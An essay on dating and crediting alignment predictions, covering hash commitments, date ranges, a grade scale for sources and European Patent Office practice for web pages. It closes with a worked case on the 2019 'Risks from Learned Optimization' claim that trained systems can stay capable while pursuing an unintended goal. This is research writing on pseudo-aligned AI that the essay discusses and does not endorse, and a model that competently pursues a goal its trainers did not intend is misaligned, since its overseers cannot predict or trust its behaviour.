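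A Merkle tree makes this even easier, because the person can combine all 1,024 hashes into one, publish only that, and later reveal a single file with the ten other values that link it to the published hash. With OpenTimestamps, outsiders can't tell whether the neighbouring values in a proof came from strangers or from the same author.

A long, carefully argued essay is less reassuring as the revealed text than it used to be. Few people would write a hundred contradictory essays themselves, but language models can now write that many in an afternoon.

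The author can remedy this by accepting limits when making the commitment. Ines can publish the direct hash of one file under her own name, state the topic in plain words, say that it is her only commitment on that topic, and promise to reveal the file by a certain date whether or not its claim turns out to be right. If she later reveals a second commitment on the same topic, or fails to reveal the file by that date, readers can hold it against her. She could still have made other commitments under a false name, but she could not claim credit for one without revealing that she had hidden it.

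One LessWrong user built a tool that encrypts a claim, displays its hash and a plain description of the topic, and automatically reveals the claim at a preset time. An author who uses it can't quietly keep a failed prediction hidden, but users have to trust whoever holds the master key.

The difference between a sealed prediction and a sealed text has caused confusion on LessWrong. One user who posted a hash later explained that it had never been a prediction. They had wanted to be able to prove they had written something in advance, but never needed to. They thought this was fine, but promised to make it clearer in future when a hash wasn't a prediction. Readers can't tell from a bare hash whether it seals a prediction or some other text, so an unrevealed hash shouldn't count as a success or a failure unless the author said at the time that it was a forecast.

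### How much credit to give

Under a strict standard, an author gets credit only for wording that was publicly fixed before the cut-off, either as readable text or as a properly limited hash commitment. Under a lenient standard, the author also gets credit for private writing if the evidence for its date and wording is good enough.

The best argument for strictness is that outsiders can't count private failures. Public writers have their bad predictions quoted back at them for years, while someone with private memos can choose which ones to show. Treating the two records alike rewards the second person for privacy. Anyone who now wants credit for a private claim can easily publish a hash of it.

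In the published MIRI logs, Yudkowsky argues that not every good idea belongs in the same category as Newton's theory of gravity, which made bold experimental predictions. Ngo answers that he wants advance predictions mainly because they help him tell whether an abstract theory is precise enough to predict anything. He compares this to asking people to bet, which helps to distinguish "post-hoc confabulations from actual predictions". A private memo that its author interprets only after the result doesn't help much with this, because nobody could ask beforehand what would count against it. Yudkowsky's point may be a reason to value an argument that made no prediction, but it isn't a reason to treat that argument as a prediction.

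The best argument for leniency is that a track record is supposed to show whose reasoning works, and people reason in private. If Amodei foresaw in 2017 how far scaling would go, he had good judgment then, even though the essay stayed inside OpenAI. Ignoring strong evidence of that foresight means knowingly misjudging him. The strict rule also encourages people to publish ideas that they have good reason to withhold. MIRI's researchers would get no credit for a correct but dangerous insight unless they had thought to commit to it at the time, and few people in 2018 were thinking about how to prove in 2026 what they had known.

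The strict rule seems better for comparing forecasters' records, because selective release distorts a success rate much more than it distorts a single case. The lenient rule is reasonable for deciding whether one person had one idea, if the exact text is available, someone other than the author supports its date, and readers know roughly what else the author could have released. Amodei's essay meets the first two conditions fairly well for results from 2020 onwards, but meets the third less well while its remaining pages are unpublished. Sutton still gets credit for publishing before Amodei, even if Amodei wrote first.

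## Combining the evidence into a date range and a verdict

Ines's sentence about Corvid-2 has left traces in several places, and most of them limit when she can have written "it will hide others as well":

| Evidence | Limit on the wording |
|---|---|
| The developer announces the name Corvid-2, 14 February | Earliest possible date: 14 February |
| Her private notes, dated 3 March | Latest possible date: 3 March |
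| Her email to two colleagues, 20 April | Latest possible date: 20 April |
| Archive capture of her post with "may", 21 May | None |
| Stored revision with "will", 22 May | Latest possible date: 22 May |
| A commenter quotes the full sentence, 24 May | Latest possible date: 24 May |
| Archive capture with "will", 27 May | Latest possible date: 27 May |

To combine them, take the latest of the earliest possible dates and the earliest of the latest possible dates. In symbols, if the sources give earliest possible dates $e_1, e_2, \dots$ and latest possible dates $l_1, l_2, \dots$, then the wording dates from a time $w$ with

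$$\max(e_1, e_2, \dots) \le w \le \min(l_1, l_2, \dots).$$

Only well-supported dates belong in this formula. It uses the most extreme date on each side, so a single bad date can set the limit even if many good ones contradict it.

The latest Ines could have written her sentence is 3 March if the reader believes her notes, 20 April if the reader accepts only the email, and 24 May if the reader accepts only evidence that strangers can check. All three dates are before the laboratory's preprint of 1 June, so the verdict is the same for each. The best date to report is 24 May because it is the most secure, and it puts her sentence at least eight days before the preprint.

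If the cut-off is 2 May, though, when the laboratory first saw its numbers, the verdict depends on how reliable the email is. A reader who decides to trust emails only at this point is choosing the standard to fit the answer. It's safer to work out the range twice, once from the strongest sources and once from all credible ones, and to report both if they lead to different verdicts.

### Before, after or undecided

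The range can fall before the cut-off, after it, or on both sides of it. A verdict of "before" should give the gap as a minimum ("at least eight days"). A verdict of "after" applies only to the wording in question, since the author may have made a similar claim earlier in other words, which would need its own range. If the verdict is "undecided", it is most useful to add which missing document would settle it.

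Vague dates should be rounded in the direction that widens the range. If a source gives only "June 2019", the latest possible date is 30 June. If a source says a model came out in 2022, a sentence about the model could be as old as 1 January 2022.

A calendar date with no time zone covers 50 hours. The first of June, for example, begins at 10:00 UTC on 31 May in the easternmost time zone and ends at 12:00 UTC on 2 June in the westernmost. Two such dates are certain to be in the right order only if they are at least three days apart. If they are closer, the order is undecided unless the reader has exact times. Numerical dates can also be ambiguous, because 5/6/2021 means 5 June in Europe and 6 May in the United States.

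### When sources disagree

Many conflicts are only apparent. Ines had written "will" by 20 April, because the email from that date contains it. The capture of 21 May has "may", but it shows only what was on the page that day, so it doesn't establish that she wrote "will" later.

If the earliest possible date really is later than the latest one, the most likely causes are that two sources have slightly different wordings, that somebody attached one version's date to another version's text, or that a witness's comment has changed since its date. If none of these explains the conflict, the reader can recheck the verdict with each disputed source left out in turn. If the verdict stays the same every time, it doesn't depend on the conflict. For example, Amodei's essay on scaling is earlier than GPT-3 on either of its possible dates. If the verdict changes and neither source is clearly better,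 the order is undecided.

Agreement between sources can mislead too, because sources copy one another. If two sources each have a 5% chance of giving a wrong date and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. But if the second source took its date from the first, the chance is still 5%.

The source of each date matters here. The comment of 24 May is useful because it copies Ines's words, and the site dated it separately. A paper index that takes its date from arXiv adds no further evidence for that date. Two dates that share a mistake or match to the second usually come from the same source.

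### A scale for the strength of a date

It helps to grade each date, so that other people can see how much weight it can bear. Five grades are enough:

| Grade | Typical evidence | How the date could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | A text that an independent party fixed at the time and anyone can read: an arXiv version, conference proceedings, an archive capture, or a released file whose hash is in Bitcoin | arXiv, the publisher or the archive made an error or altered its records |
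| B | A record kept by a service that the author doesn't control: a stored revision on a forum, or an email signed by a university's server | The service made an error, or its records have gaps that outsiders can't see |
| C | Another person's dated quotation, or a recipient's own copy | That person edited the text later or wants to help the author |
| D | The date on a page or document whose text may have changed since | The author reworded the text, and the date stayed the same |
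| E | The author's statement or memory, with no dated text | The author misremembers or is dishonest |

The order depends mainly on who could have changed the words and whether that person gains from an early date. At A, someone with no stake in the dispute holds the text, and anyone can compare it with the claim. At B, the holder is just as neutral, but outsiders may not be able to inspect the record. At C, the evidence depends on one person, who usually has less to gain than the author but may be careless.

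C ranks above D because a quotation ties a date to the sentence itself. A forum's page date does not, even though it comes from a computer rather than a person. E is last because there is no wording to compare and the only witness is the person who would get the credit.

The details of a case can override this order. Separate quotations of the same sentence by two opponents are better evidence than a revision log that leaves out small edits, and a capture from Archive.today deserves less than an A. The grade covers only the date. If an author sealed 1,024 contradictory files, the one that turned out to be right can earn an A for its date, but the author deserves no credit for foresight.

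### How the European Patent Office dates web pages

Patent examiners face nearly the same problem. An invention must be new to be patented, so a public web page that described it before the relevant date (usually the day of the application) rules out a patent. The examiner has to show that the page was public before that date.

The European Patent Office (EPO) guidelines, in the section *7.5 Internet disclosures*, tell examiners to establish a publication date in two stages. Examiners first assess whether the date is correct, and then whether the content in question was public on that date. The EPO (2009) had already separated these questions in an earlier notice. They correspond to dating a post and dating a sentence in it.

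Under the EPO's *7.5.3 Burden of proof*, examiners can rely on the computer-generated times on blogs, discussion groups and wiki histories. A computer's clock may be imprecise, but many internet services stop working if the time is wrong. Examiners can also treat a page's "last modified" date as its publication date if nothing suggests otherwise. This is cautious because a page can't have been modified before it existed.

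The EPO ranks sources in a similar way to the scale above. It rates the reliability of online technical journals from scientific publishers as "very high", the same as for printed journals. An older edition of the guidelines, in a section called *Other "print equivalent" publications*, discusses arXiv alongside universities, newspapers and standards bodies, whose dates the office generally considers reliable. The EPO says the reliability of forums and blogs "may vary".

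If a page has no date, or the applicant has shown that its date is unreliable, the EPO lets examiners look for other evidence:

- archive captures
- edit histories and automatic timestamps
- the date on which a search engine indexed the page
- dates hidden in the page's code, if the examiner can tell the applicant how to find them
- copies on mirror sites
- statements from the page's author or owner, which examiners weigh separately

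In the view of the European Patent Office (EPO), gaps in the Internet Archive do not make its existing captures less credible. The EPO also warns that an archived page can mix frames from different dates, and requires the examiner to check that the cited date belongs to the right content.

A web page with no obtainable date can't count against the current patent application. But if the examiner mentions it in the search report, the patent office can use it against future applications, treating the day it was retrieved as its publication date. Readers of alignment arguments can likewise save an undated claim today. The saved copy can't show that the claim came before results that are already out, but it records the claim's wording before any later results appear.

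The EPO recently changed how it describes the standard of proof. The April 2025 edition of its guidelines applied the "balance of probabilities" to web pages but, oddly, added that a merely probable date was not enough, because the examiner had to be convinced, though not beyond reasonable doubt. According to the *Notice from the European Patent Office dated 2 December 2025* (2026), the April 2026 edition drops the choice between two named standards and requires the examiner or board to be convinced of the alleged fact, given the evidence and the circumstances of the case.

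The law firm Keltie explains the reason for the change in *Revised EPC Guidelines 2026* (2026). The European Patent Office's appeal boards usually asked which version of the facts was more likely, but often demanded proof "up to the hilt" when one party held all the evidence. Parties then argued about which standard applied instead of about the evidence. The change looks small for web pages, since examiners already had to be convinced.

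Another firm's summary, Reddie's *Updated EPO Guidelines come into force on 1 April 2026* (2026), quotes the new text's statement that there are "no firm rules" about which types of evidence are convincing. This is a fair objection to any letter scale, including the one above. The letters help explain a judgment to somebody else, but a good reason to distrust a grade A source should outweigh its grade.

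Page dates call for more caution in alignment disputes than in patent cases. The EPO generally accepts an explicit date at face value and leaves it to the applicant to disprove it. It considers tampering very unlikely because an examiner finds the page among an enormous amount of other material, and the page's author has probably never heard of the application. In a dispute about who predicted what, the page's author or an admirer has often pointed the reader to it. The EPO recognises this problem in opposition proceedings, where a rival challenges a patent, and takes into account the interests of whoever submits the page and when they submitted it.

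Exact wording also matters more in an alignment dispute. A patent examiner wants to know whether a page disclosed the invention, which a description can usually do in many different words, but a prediction can depend on whether a sentence had "may" or "will" in it. Most of the effort in an alignment dispute therefore goes into the second stage of the office's test, establishing whether this content was there on that date, and a correct timestamp doesn't help with that.

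The office's burden of proof is still a good model. In an older edition, under *GL G IV 7.5.3 Burden of proof*, the examiner has to support the objection first, and then the applicant has to answer it. Similarly, whoever wants credit for a prediction should first produce a dated wording. A sceptic then needs a specific reason to doubt it, such as a later edit or a mismatched quotation. The mere possibility that somebody changed the text isn't enough reason to doubt an arXiv version, though it is a reasonable worry about an old forum post.

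### A worked case: "Risks from Learned Optimization"

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a trained system can stay capable while pursuing a goal other than the one it was trained on. The cut-off is 28 May 2021, when Koch, Langosco and colleagues first posted their experiments with agents that behave this way on arXiv, under a title they later changed.

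In section 1.3, Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that competently pursues the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations: "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." The word "might" makes this a claim about what is possible, so one clear example would confirm it, but finding many well-behaved systems would not refute it.

The sentence is about pseudo-aligned systems, so its meaning also depends on the paper's definitions. In the paper, a mesa-optimizer is a trained system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally for options that score well on some objective. The base objective is the one used in training. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its own objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not on all the data it may meet later. The claim counts as made on the sentence's date only if these definitions are at least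 as old as the sentence.

They illustrate it with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. The training rewards

$$O_{\text{base}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached a door} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

but on those mazes it gives the same scores as

$$O_{\text{alt}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent reached something red} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

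In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the agent might skilfully find either the doors or the red objects. This is closer to a testable forecast than the general sentence, because it describes an experiment and what failure would look like.

**The possible dates.** The text appeared on the forums and on arXiv within a week:

| Source | Date | Days before the cut-off | Grade for this sentence |
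|---|---|---|---|
| First post of the forum sequence | 31 May 2019 | 728 | D |
| arXiv v1 | 5 June 2019 | 723 | A, if it has the sentence |
| arXiv v2 | 11 June 2019 | 717 | A, if it has the sentence |
| Podcast interview with Hubinger | 17 February 2021 | 100 | None, unless he states the claim |
| arXiv v3 | 1 December 2021 | 187 days after | A, but too late |

The forum version, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, has five posts, each corresponding to a section of the paper. Section 1.3 is part of the introduction, so only the first post's date matters.

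The forum date is five days earlier than arXiv's v1, but the authors can edit a forum post. Five days don't matter when the gap is almost two years, so v1 is the better source to rely on. MIRI's page for *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced ML Systems* lists copies on arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. All three are copies of one text by the same people, so matching wording doesn't make them three independent pieces of evidence.

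**Later edits.** Anyone who looks up the paper today normally gets v3, which the authors submitted in December 2021, about six months after the experiments came out. Its title page still has the date of v2, "June 11, 2019". A reader who quotes the sentence from v3 and relies on that date has only grade D evidence, even though the file comes from arXiv, because the authors could have read about the experiments and sharpened their wording to match before submitting v3.

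The sentence is in v3. If v1 also contains it, along with the definitions, the claim existed 723 days before the cut-off, and any later changes to the paper are irrelevant. If the sentence first appears in v2, the gap is 717 days. If it is in neither, arXiv alone can't establish the order, and the reader would need an early capture of the forum post or a quotation from before 28 May 2021. It is unconfirmed whether v1 contains the sentence, but a reader can check by opening v1 and searching for "capabilities might generalize".

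It would be surprising if v1 lacked the sentence. The forum sequence has a post called "The Inner Alignment Problem", which corresponds to section 3 of the paper. That section covers the kinds of pseudo-alignment defined in section 1.3, so the basic distinction was probably already in v1, though the authors could have added a short summary of it later.

Other evidence adds less. The first forum post, by Hubinger and colleagues, thanks 14 people by name for comments on earlier versions, so drafts were circulating before 31 May 2019. One of those people might still have a copy with the sentence. Hubinger also explained the paper on the podcast AXRP (2021), describing mesa-optimization as the opposite of meta-optimization, with the second optimizer one level below instead of one level above. The interview shows that the paper's main concept was being discussed publicly 100 days before the cut-off,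 but it can't date the sentence unless he says something equivalent in it.

If v1 has the sentence, the verdict is the same whether the authors wrote it in 2018 or on the day they submitted the paper, so an earliest possible date isn't needed here.

The experimenters probably drew on the claim. The 2021 conference abstract by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey describes the failure in words very close to the 2019 sentence. They also claim the first "explicit" demonstrations, which makes most sense if people had already described such failures without demonstrating them. The reference list and acknowledgements in the first arXiv version of the experiments could confirm the connection.

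Influence in this direction doesn't change the claim's priority, but it does affect how much the match shows. If the experimenters knew about the red doors and built environments where two goals looked the same in training, their result shows that the failure can happen when somebody sets up the conditions for it, which is what the sentence claimed. The result is little evidence of how often the failure would occur in systems that nobody designed to show it, and the 2019 claim shouldn't be counted as a forecast of that.

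The experiments also test only part of the claim. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal structure and say that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is one. An agent that competently navigates to the wrong place has behaved as they warned, but showing that it was a mesa-optimizer would require finding the search process inside it. The experiments' abstract reports behaviour, so it supports the claim as a description of what trained agents can do, but leaves open whether the mechanism in the paper was responsible.

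### The model entry

An entry should fit beside the claim but include enough detail for a stranger to repeat the work. The European Patent Office (EPO) requires its examiners to give the day they retrieved a page and explain how they obtained its date. It's good to do the same for anything on a forum. For an arXiv paper, the version number is enough because that version can't change.

| | |
|---|---|
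| **Sentence** | "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not" (section 1.3, with the definitions of mesa-optimizer and pseudo-aligned) |
| **Source and version** | Hubinger and colleagues, arXiv v1, 5 June 2019; wording taken from v3 and still to be matched with v1 |
| **Range** | Earliest possible date not established; latest possible date 5 June 2019 if v1 has the sentence, otherwise to be set from v2 or an early copy of the forum post |
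| **Strength** | A once the sentence is found in v1; D until then, on the forum's page date |
| **Cut-off** | 28 May 2021, first arXiv posting of the experiments |
| **Verdict** | Before, by at least 723 days; provisional until somebody checks v1 |
| **Doubts** | v3 is later than the cut-off; the experimenters probably knew the claim; the experiments tested behaviour, not whether the agents were mesa-optimizers |
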